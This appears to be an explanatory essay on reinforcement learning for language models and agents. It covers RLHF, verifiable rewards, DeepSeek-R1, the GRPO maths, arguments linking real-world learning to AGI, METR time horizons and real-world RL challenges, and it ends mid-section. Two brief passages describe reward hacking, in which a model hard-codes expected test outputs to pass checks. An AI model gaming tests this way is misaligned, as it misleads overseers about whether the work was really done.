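# Reinforcement learning in real environments as a step toward AGI

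## From reasoning models to agents that learn by acting

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how good the result was, and is trained to make the actions that led to reward more likely. For decades, RL's best-known successes came in games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human Go players in 2016, relied on it. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learned mainly by predicting the next word of human-written text. During 2024, however, AI companies began to spend a growing share of their training budgets on later stages of training, many of which use RL, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025).

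This led to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are trained largely on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and code. Open reinforcement learning, a descriptive phrase rather than a standard term, would extend this training to tasks, users and outcomes that nobody fixed in advance. Feedback would come from live events, such as a software change that breaks something a week later. Many researchers regard this as a key step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, because a system trained this way would depend less on what people have already written down.

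### The loop of observation, action and reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature (the observation) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Then the room warms or cools and the loop repeats. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many tries it learns a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off above", without being told how fast the room heats.

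An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action by giving each possible action a probability. In a language model, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes. The agent's environment is everything it observes and acts on, which for a chatbot or a coding assistant includes the user.

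A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A reset returns the environment to its starting state for another attempt. Resetting a mathematics problem is immediate, since the trainer only has to show it again, but resetting a real room means waiting for the air to cool. Much of current practice relies on quick resets. In *RAGEN*, for example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three toy puzzles and a simulated web shop, running sixteen rollouts from each of eight starting states in every batch.

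### Why imitation was not enough

A language model does not start from random behaviour as the thermostat does, because its first stage of training, pretraining, is a form of imitation. A known weakness of imitation is that small errors can lead to larger ones. Understanding AI describes how Stephane Ross trained a neural network around 2009 to copy the way he played a kart-racing video game. Ross was a good driver and stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings held almost no examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the network drifted a little, it faced unfamiliar situations and made worse errors, and the kart soon went off the track. Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell called these compounding errors. To correct them, they let the network drive while Ross supplied the button presses he would have made, and after a few laps of this the kart stayed on the road.

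The newsletter suggests that the same cause may explain the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two 2023 projects that prompted GPT-4 repeatedly to try to get it to finish long tasks. GPT-4 could write a reasonable to-do list, but an early mistake often made all the later steps go wrong. No company can hire enough people to correct every mistake a language model might make, so the feedback had to become automatic.

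RL from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used answer. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will prefer. RL then trains the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the RL itself. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style and subtle preferences. It is also a very short form of RL, in which the model gets one score for one response to one prompt, and its response doesn't affect the next prompt.

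RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it compiles the code and runs tests. In 2024, the research institute Ai2 used RLVR as a small final stage in training its model Tülu 3, with about 10,000 prompts. A year later, RLVR was a standard part of training. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" and credited it with getting models to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth over them.

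A program works better for scoring here than a learned reward model, largely because of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Fixed rules can be exploited in fewer ways than a neural network's estimate of what people like, but they can still be exploited. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

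### DeepSeek-R1

The clearest public record of what RLVR does is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the R1 model it released in January 2025. For a preliminary version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions with sixteen attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but it did not score the reasoning itself.

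On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the human competitors' average. It reached 86.7% using the most common of sixteen answers. As training went on, responses grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches. At one point, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work.

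DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's reasoning ability partly to potential already present in the pretrained model, whose training text included a good deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. RL increased the frequency of useful habits that the model already showed occasionally. It did not improve qualities that the reward left out. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce the R1 that it released.

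To avoid reward hacking, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. In R1's final RL stage, it added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. It left open how to scale RL for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker.

### The update in one formula

All of these methods change the weights by some version of the policy gradient. Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns, then, in a form equivalent to the one that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive,

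$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ \Big( \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big) \cdot R(\tau) \Big]$$

The term after the sum sign is the direction in which to change the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The formula adds up these changes over the whole rollout, multiplies the sum by the reward, and averages the result over many rollouts.

The formula does not include the rules of the environment. The probability of a rollout depends on both the policy's choices and the environment's responses, but only the choices depend on the weights, so the environment's part drops out of the derivative. A learner therefore doesn't need to know how a website or a cooling plant works, as long as it can try things and receive a score. The drawback is that the average runs over rollouts from the current policy, as the subscript under the expectation indicates.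 Once the weights change, old rollouts no longer come from the current policy, which is why trainers want on-policy data, produced by the same version of the model that they are training.

Raw reward is a poor multiplier, since a score of 1 on an easy problem means less than a score of 1 on a hard one. What matters is whether an attempt went better than usual, a quantity called the advantage. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the usual result. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dispenses with that network. It samples $G$ attempts at the same problem and compares each with the group:

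$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each attempt's score is its reward minus this average, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more likely and, a third as strongly, those of the six failures less likely. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would score only +0.125 and the failure −0.875. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that some training systems discard such groups of attempts and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures.

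The original GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ successes in $G$ attempts (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the scores become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, because the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The paper also attributes part of R1-Zero's growing length to GRPO's formula, which spreads an attempt's score over its tokens and so penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's later model uses the plain subtraction, without dividing by the standard deviation.

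Either way, every token in an attempt receives the same score, including mistaken steps in an attempt that reached the right answer. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer. The method also needs several attempts at the same problem from the same starting point, which a live user seldom provides.

### What makes a reasoning model an agent

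R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. After the question, it read only tokens it had written itself. It was also only slightly better than its predecessor at software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little RL because each evaluation took too long.

An agent takes a series of actions toward a goal and sees the result of each. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding code that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. For example, when a coding agent writes a command to run tests, the harness runs them and adds any error message to the model's input. The model then chooses what to do next. This loop can repeat for hundreds of steps without human intervention.

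The same mathematics applies to agents, with one correction. An agent's rollout interleaves the model's own tokens with observations that the policy did not choose (web pages, error messages, a user's reply). Shen and colleagues explain that training must leave these observations out of the update, since otherwise the model would receive credit for text it never wrote. The observations still matter, because each later action depends on them. An agent's next situation can depend on a server, a market or a person's mood, whereas a reasoning model's next situation is just the old text plus one more token.

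Wang and colleagues found that training could be unstable. In their puzzle environments, methods designed for single answers often improved the models' performance at first, but then it collapsed. The models' varied reasoning shrank to a few stock phrases that had earned reward before, which the researchers called the "Echo Trap". Training in the simulated shop went well, perhaps because the model already did fairly well there before training. These models had only half a billion to three billion weights, tiny by commercial standards, so the result shows a way training can fail more than it shows what large companies can do. Lambert reports that by late 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models with extensive RL and then merging their skills into one model, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

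### Acting and learning

An agent can act in a real environment, for example by booking a flight or editing a company's code, without learning from it. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback from the world to adapt their policy, but this definition covers two quite different processes.

In-context learning adapts the model to information in the current session without changing its weights. A coding agent does this when it reads an error message and tries a different fix. In a new session, the same model may repeat the mistake. A harness can save notes and show them to the model next time, which carries information forward but still leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining changes the weights, so the next session begins with a different policy. This is called learning from deployment when the training data comes from people using the system. Van Duijn and colleagues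 doubt that retraining can be quick enough for most agents that need to adapt on the spot, and recommend using context or the harness instead.

An agent can also act in an open world after learning in a closed one. A model can learn a great deal in a sandbox, an isolated copy of some software, and then work among real users with its weights frozen.

How much this matters for AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined, and there is no agreed definition. Some definitions are based on what a system can do, such as most of the paid work people do at a computer. A model with frozen weights could in principle meet such a definition if its training were broad enough. Other definitions are based on how well a system learns skills its makers never prepared it for, and under those, the ability to learn on the job is a large part of AGI.

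## Why learning from the real world is seen as a step toward AGI

Several arguments link AGI to the real world. Some are reasons to let AI systems act in real environments, while others are reasons to go further and change a model's weights afterwards.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress toward AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels as (1) chatbots, with conversational language; (2) reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; (3) agents, "systems that can take actions"; (4) innovators, which can aid in invention; and (5) organizations, which can do the work of an organization. OpenAI's leaders said the company was at level 1 but close to level 2. The Bloomberg article, as republished by The Edge Singapore, described level 3 as systems that can spend several days taking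 actions on a user's behalf.

The scale made acting for a user a stage on the way to AGI, but OpenAI gave no public argument for the order of its levels. Level 2 meant solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate. Many people who can't do that can still arrange a house move over several days, so acting for a user doesn't obviously require level 2. Level 5 doesn't obviously require level 4 either, since a bakery does the work of an organization without inventing anything. The early mistakes that derailed AutoGPT do give the order some support, because they suggest that language models had to reason better before they could be useful agents.

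Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI is not on the list. OpenAI defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which could fit level 4, level 5 or something beyond them. Google DeepMind's scale from the year before ranks systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and has no separate level for agents. None of OpenAI's levels mentions learning. A model whose weights never change after release could reach level 3, so OpenAI's scale is at most a reason to build systems that act.

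### Experience as a source of data

The best-known argument for learning from experience comes from David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. Even with more human data, a model would still be limited, because that data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. A fixed method of generating synthetic data would help only until a strong model outgrew it. They conclude that the data must improve as the learner improves, and that an agent's own experience provides such data.

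Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

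These systems show that trial and error can go beyond imitation. But a proof checker and a Go board allow instant resets and exact scores, so the examples support RLVR at least as well as they support learning in the open world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulation to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. Their claim about supply is less well supported, since they call the slowdown in progress from human data alone demonstrable but give no measurements. The ceiling applies to models that only imitate, and developers had added RL to their leading models well before 2025.

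Silver and Sutton expect that the new agents, unlike chatbots, will learn from long streams of experience, act in and observe an environment directly, get their rewards from that environment, and plan from what they have experienced.

A stream is a continuous history that carries information forward for months or years. The paper's example is a health agent connected to a user's wearable sensors, which follows sleep and activity over many months and adjusts its advice. Such an agent could take steps that have no immediate benefit, or even do some harm, to reach a later goal. The argument for streams is an analogy with people and animals, whose lives run as one stream. The analogy suggests that streams are useful but doesn't show that AGI requires them. A footnote defines RL broadly enough to include adaptation within the context, so a long stream does not by itself require any change to the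 weights.

With grounded actions and observations, an agent can do more than exchange text with a user. It could use the same screens as a person, call other software directly, or operate a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm. This part of the proposal had the most support in 2025, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already released prototypes that used a computer through its ordinary interface.

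A grounded reward measures what an action caused, and it can come from a human. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was good supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is judging in advance. Silver and Sutton argue that advance judgement limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. This argument applies wherever raters make consistent mistakes. They also say there will be no shortage of signals that could act as rewards, such as exam results, profit, energy consumption and resting heart rate. The difficulty is finding signals that reliably reflect whether an agent acted well, since profit can rise through fraud and a person's heart rate depends on much besides an assistant's advice. Silver and Sutton sketch a way for users to guide the choice of signals, but report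 no test of it.

Planning from experience relies on a world model, which predicts the consequences of the agent's own actions. Before recommending a gym, the health agent might predict how going there would change the user's sleep and heart rate. Silver and Sutton support learning from experience with an argument from the history of science. An agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. The argument is persuasive about the need for experiments, but it doesn't establish that the same system must run them and then retrain on the results, since a model could also read about experiments that others had done. Silver and Sutton also assert, without argument,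 that more efficient mechanisms of thought than human language "surely exist".

No experiment in the paper combines the four features. Silver and Sutton believe that existing technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation. Yet they call for new work on exploration, world models and estimating long-run reward from streams that haven't finished, which make up a large part of what such an agent would need. They expect experience to far exceed human data in scale, but note that physical experience takes time, as a drug trial does, and may slow AI's improvement of itself. Both are now pursuing the idea at new laboratories, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab.

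### Tests that don't resemble work

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025), then a researcher at OpenAI, observed that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on the bar exam, yet the economy had hardly changed. He called this the utility problem and suggested that it has a simple root cause: the usual tests of AI differ from real work in basic ways.

In a test, an agent normally receives a task, works alone and gets a score. Real tasks, such as customer service, involve questions, corrections and changes of mind, so some newer tests include a person or a simulated user.

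Tests also treat tasks as independent. If a test has 500 tasks, researchers run each one separately and report the average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the result on task $i$. Under this procedure, nothing that an agent finds out on task 1 can help it on task 500. A software engineer at Google, in Yao's example, solves problems in the company's code better and better as she gets to know it. An agent may solve many problems in the same code without gaining any such familiarity. The average would look the same for an agent that could have learned from the sequence and one that couldn't, which leaves researchers with little incentive to build the former.

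Yao's diagnosis is plausible, but the economic observation isn't enough to establish it. Companies take years to reorganise around any new technology, and a tool that fails unpredictably may save little time even when its average score is high. Hong (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, testing six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. The gap between scores and usefulness evidently remained, though the result alone doesn't show whether the models lacked familiarity with Epoch, good judgement or something else.

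Solving the utility problem may not require retraining either. Yao asks for better tests and for long-term memory, and an agent could gain some of the Google engineer's familiarity from notes it reads at the start of each task.

### Information that appears only in use

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes the most direct case for changing the weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) argues that the most valuable information for a model appears only after release, when it becomes clear what people want from the model, how their organizations really operate and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He estimates that AI laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, which does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom case studies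 but never an internship.

Patel adds that some skills cannot be taught adequately in artificial training environments. To learn how to build a business or win an election, an agent has to deal with people outside the data center, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision won it, and Patel considers this kind of repetition as important to current training as a checkable result. A model will have to learn such skills from a small amount of messy experience, if it can learn them at all.

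Current models are bad at learning from one user's sessions, because training by weight updates needs far more examples than a person would, and those sessions supply very few. Patel accepts this, noting that existing products that learn from use pick up one common skill from millions of people, not different things for different users. Still, because those products exist, laboratories aren't discarding all the information from deployment. Engineers can also study an agent's failures and write new training tasks based on them, though this is slow. Patel makes a good case that the information is valuable, but a weaker one that anybody knows how to use it.

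In his account, RLVR still has a role, which is to make an agent competent enough to begin gaining experience. For the end of 2027, he forecasts an agent that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, further training would add what the agent had learned to the base model, so all its other users would benefit.

### The case for checkable tasks and long sessions

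A serious opposing view, which Patel describes as the main research bet of the AI laboratories, is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general habits of problem-solving. It will learn to recover from errors, cope with ambiguity and keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks. It then won't need prior practice with elections or company-building, because it can learn the particulars of each case during the session. In Patel's illustration, such a system placed in Texas politics in 1948 would give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning a Senate seat than he could give himself.

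On this view, sample efficiency during training matters little. Patel estimates that current models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, but a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. Users benefit from how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. Managers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a session could hold six months of documents, conversations and mistakes, the model could do the equivalent learning in context, without changes to its weights.

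The recent history of the field gives this view some support. Researchers in natural language processing once worked on many supposedly fundamental problems, and companies later solved most of them by training larger language models. Yao describes something similar in RL. In the 2010s, OpenAI tried to turn the digital world into a set of game-like environments. Its agents mastered the video game Dota 2, but skill in one domain didn't transfer to another, and they never came close to using the web. Yao had the same problem in 2019 with an agent built on GPT-2 that played text adventures. The agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't help it play the next one.

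In Yao's account, pretraining and reasoning removed the obstacle. An agent can now apply general knowledge to a game it has never seen by reasoning that a dungeon is dangerous, that it therefore needs a weapon, and that locked chests may contain one. Yao concluded that RL "finally generalizes", since one recipe now worked for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and control of a mouse and keyboard. Although Yao also raised the utility problem, this conclusion supports the other side of the argument. If the recipe extends that far, agents in the real world may need better memory and better tests, but not a new way to learn.

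Fixed weights also have practical advantages. A developer can test one version thoroughly and give it to everyone. An update based on one customer's work might change the model's behaviour for others or expose confidential information.

The bet's success depends largely on how well skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks, which Patel calls an open empirical question. As evidence against strong transfer, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones. If so, training on office tasks may not prepare it to build a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. It concerns the length of the input, and developers might solve that problem by training on longer inputs.

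The other crux is whether an agent's notes are enough to preserve what it learned once a session ends. Patel doubts that they are. He imagines teaching the saxophone by having a beginner try it, then giving that student's notes on what went wrong to another beginner. The comparison is strong for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as sensing when a negotiation is about to fail. It is much weaker for facts that are easy to write down, such as where a company keeps its sales records or that a client dislikes phone calls. A good deal of on-the-job learning consists of such facts, though no one has measured how much.

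### How far agents have come

The evaluation organization METR measures progress with a figure called the time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt them. A curve then relates success to task length. In simplified form,

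$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half.

An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave OpenAI's o3 model a time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That is evidence for the opposing view, because an agent in such a test adapts within a single attempt, without changing its weights. In November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom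 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR's previous chart showed a doubling every four months.

A time horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner. On tasks at its 50% horizon, a model is expected to fail half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with an eight-hour 50% horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take humans about two hours.

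The exact length of the time horizons is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of eight hours could then be anything from about 3.5 to 18 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples don't represent equal progress. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

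Models' time horizons are far shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores, with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The comparison is imperfect because some real requests are vague or impossible, whereas people have already completed most of the tasks in a benchmark. But impossible requests alone probably don't explain such a large gap, which is consistent with Yao's complaint about tests.

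According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November work, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, so any skill that transfers from checkable tasks has transferred unevenly.

Consumer products have also brought agents to ordinary users. Meta launched Muse in September 2026. It books, buys and negotiates for its user and runs on a separate virtual machine for each person (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in the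 same month as Muse and opened them to its cheaper Plus plan in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as able to take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching apartment listings. In another of its examples, a Dot notices that a television its user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

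That is very close to OpenAI's 2024 definition of level 3, which describes systems that act for a user over several days. The definition set no standard of reliability, so a product can meet it and still fail often. But agents that act in the real world, with real accounts and money, are now a mass-market product.

Learning is harder to see in Dots, although OpenAI says that they "learn what matters to you". According to Syzov (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, a Dot remembers preferences by drawing on its user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT and with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In-context learning is enough for this kind of memory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited release would also help the company and its users learn how people actually use Dots.

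The television refund would produce other feedback to learn from. The user approves or declines the request, and later the store pays or refuses. Both responses are consequences of what the agent did, so a record of many such cases would contain the grounded feedback that Silver and Sutton want and the deployment data that Patel thinks laboratories waste. A Dot could save the store's answer as a note and handle the next refund better. To make the underlying model better at refunds in general, OpenAI would have to train it on cases like this one, each of which happened only once.

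## What live users and systems demand of a learning agent

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it could give the model the same question sixteen times, check each answer with a program, discard the wrong ones without consequence, and reuse the question later. An agent that asks a store for a refund has none of these advantages. It can't take back a rude message or request the same refund again to test different wording. The store may take a week to reply. The user may care more about the hassle than the money, and the store may change its policy before the next refund.

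### The nine challenges

Researchers met these difficulties well before language models became agents. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using RL outside simulations. They were thinking of cooling plants, robots and recommender systems, but an assistant that works in a user's accounts faces a version of each obstacle.

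| Challenge | What reasoning-model training can assume | An assistant in a user's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning from fixed logs | The model makes fresh attempts whenever the trainer needs them | Much of the data records what the user or an older model did |
| 2. Learning on the live system from few samples | Many attempts at each problem | One attempt at each refund or booking |
| 3. Very many possible states and actions | Many possible texts, but no outside system to operate | Any message, click or payment in any connected account |
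| 4. Safety constraints | A wrong answer harms nobody | No payment without approval, no private files sent to strangers |
| 5. Hidden information and change | The prompt contains the whole problem, which stays the same | The user's intent is hidden, and websites and wishes change |
| 6. Unclear or competing goals | One correct answer | Price, comfort and speed, which the user has never ranked |
| 7. Explainability | Only the answer has to be right | The user asks why the agent cancelled a meeting |
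| 8. Real-time decisions | The problem waits while the model thinks | A fare sells out while the model thinks |
| 9. Delays | The score follows soon after the answer | A complaint arrives days later |

Fixed logs are a poor substitute for trying things out, because they record only the results of choices that somebody made.

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues tested all the challenges except explainability on simulated bodies that had to walk or balance a pole. Two leading algorithms coped well with mild versions of the problems one at a time. The researchers then combined several, delaying actions and observations by three time steps and rewards by ten, and making the sensors slightly noisy and occasionally faulty. One algorithm's score fell from 934 to 103 on a walking humanoid and from 999 to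 788 on a more stable four-legged body.

These agents began with no knowledge, so the figures don't carry over to language models, but the difficulties probably compound in the same way. An agent can easily use a late complaint if it knows what the user wanted, and it can easily discover a hidden wish if the user replies at once. But an assistant often gets a late complaint about a wish it never knew of, which is harder to learn from.

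Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, found proposed remedies for nearly every challenge, but researchers had tested most of them only in simulation and had seldom tackled several challenges together. Language models have since eased some of the nine challenges. Pretraining makes an enormous range of actions manageable and gives an agent a sensible first policy, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error that a refund request should mention the order number. Language models can also generate plain-language explanations of their choices, although these may not give the real cause.

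In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey RL systems that interact with people and focus on two remaining difficulties. An agent gets few interactions with each person, and the environment changes so much between releases that designers have to revise the system. They contrast this with an agent that beat champions of the racing game Gran Turismo. That agent learned entirely in an accurate simulator, and its developers then froze its policy because the rules of racing would stay the same.

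### Few attempts, each with a cost

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each piece of experience. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose measuring it by the smallest amount of data that brings a policy above a required level of performance. R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million attempts, while someone who travels twice a month gives an assistant 24 bookings a year to learn from.

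The obvious remedy is pooling, or learning from many users at once. A million travelers produce plenty of bookings, and most share some preferences, such as avoiding missed connections. But pooling pulls the policy toward the average user, which is bad for someone who enjoys long layovers. Partial pooling keeps a shared component and adds a smaller one for each person. Gazi and colleagues describe the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance, because a shared policy is steadier but may be wrong for a particular user, while a personal policy is right on average but erratic after a dozen interactions. When the model of users is too simple, some standard pooling algorithms may never settle on a stable policy for an individual, even as the number of users grows without limit.

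HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is a modest real version of the health agent Silver and Sutton imagined. At each decision point it either sends a suggestion or sends nothing. Its first trial used no learning algorithm and chose at random, with a 60–40 split, so that the researchers could estimate the effect of the suggestions. The second trial used those results as starting estimates for an algorithm that learned separately about each participant, with a reward based mainly on the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Planning over a longer period would have suited the goal better, because too many suggestions can tire people and lead them to delete the app. But one participant's data were too few and too noisy to learn such effects from, so the researchers estimated them once from the first trial and added the estimate to the reward.

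The algorithm also kept some randomness in its choices, so the probability of sending a suggestion never reached zero or one. Users probably took fewer steps in the short run as a result, but the researchers could later compare sending a suggestion with withholding one. A travel assistant that learned the same way would sometimes have to book the hotel it rated second-best. Few customers would agree to that, but without such variation the record contains little evidence about the alternatives.

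Some experiments are unacceptable at any price. The usual formal treatment is a constrained decision process, which maximises reward while keeping certain costs within limits:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

For an assistant, $C_1$ might count payments that the user didn't approve, with the limit $V_1$ set to zero. Physical plants have limits of the same form, on temperature for example. Someone has to write down these constraints, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that people often take them for granted and never state them. For example, a user might not think to tell an assistant not to forward a medical letter to an employer. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also note that violations are rare in logs, so an agent can't easily learn the constraints from past data.

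Designers can instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. In 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the weight given to constraints. As the weight rose, the agents quickly began to respect the limits, but too high a weight made them bad at the task. In an assistant, too high a weight might produce an agent that asks for approval at every click.

### The user's intent as part of the hidden state

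A user who asks an assistant to "find me a cheap flight to Lisbon" may want the lowest price, or may gladly pay $60 more to avoid a night in an airport. Whether the agent has done well depends on this preference, which doesn't appear on any screen.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes this situation. Write $w_t$ for the condition of the accounts and websites at step $t$, and $u_t$ for what the user wants. The full state is the pair, and the agent sees only an observation $o_t$ that depends on it:

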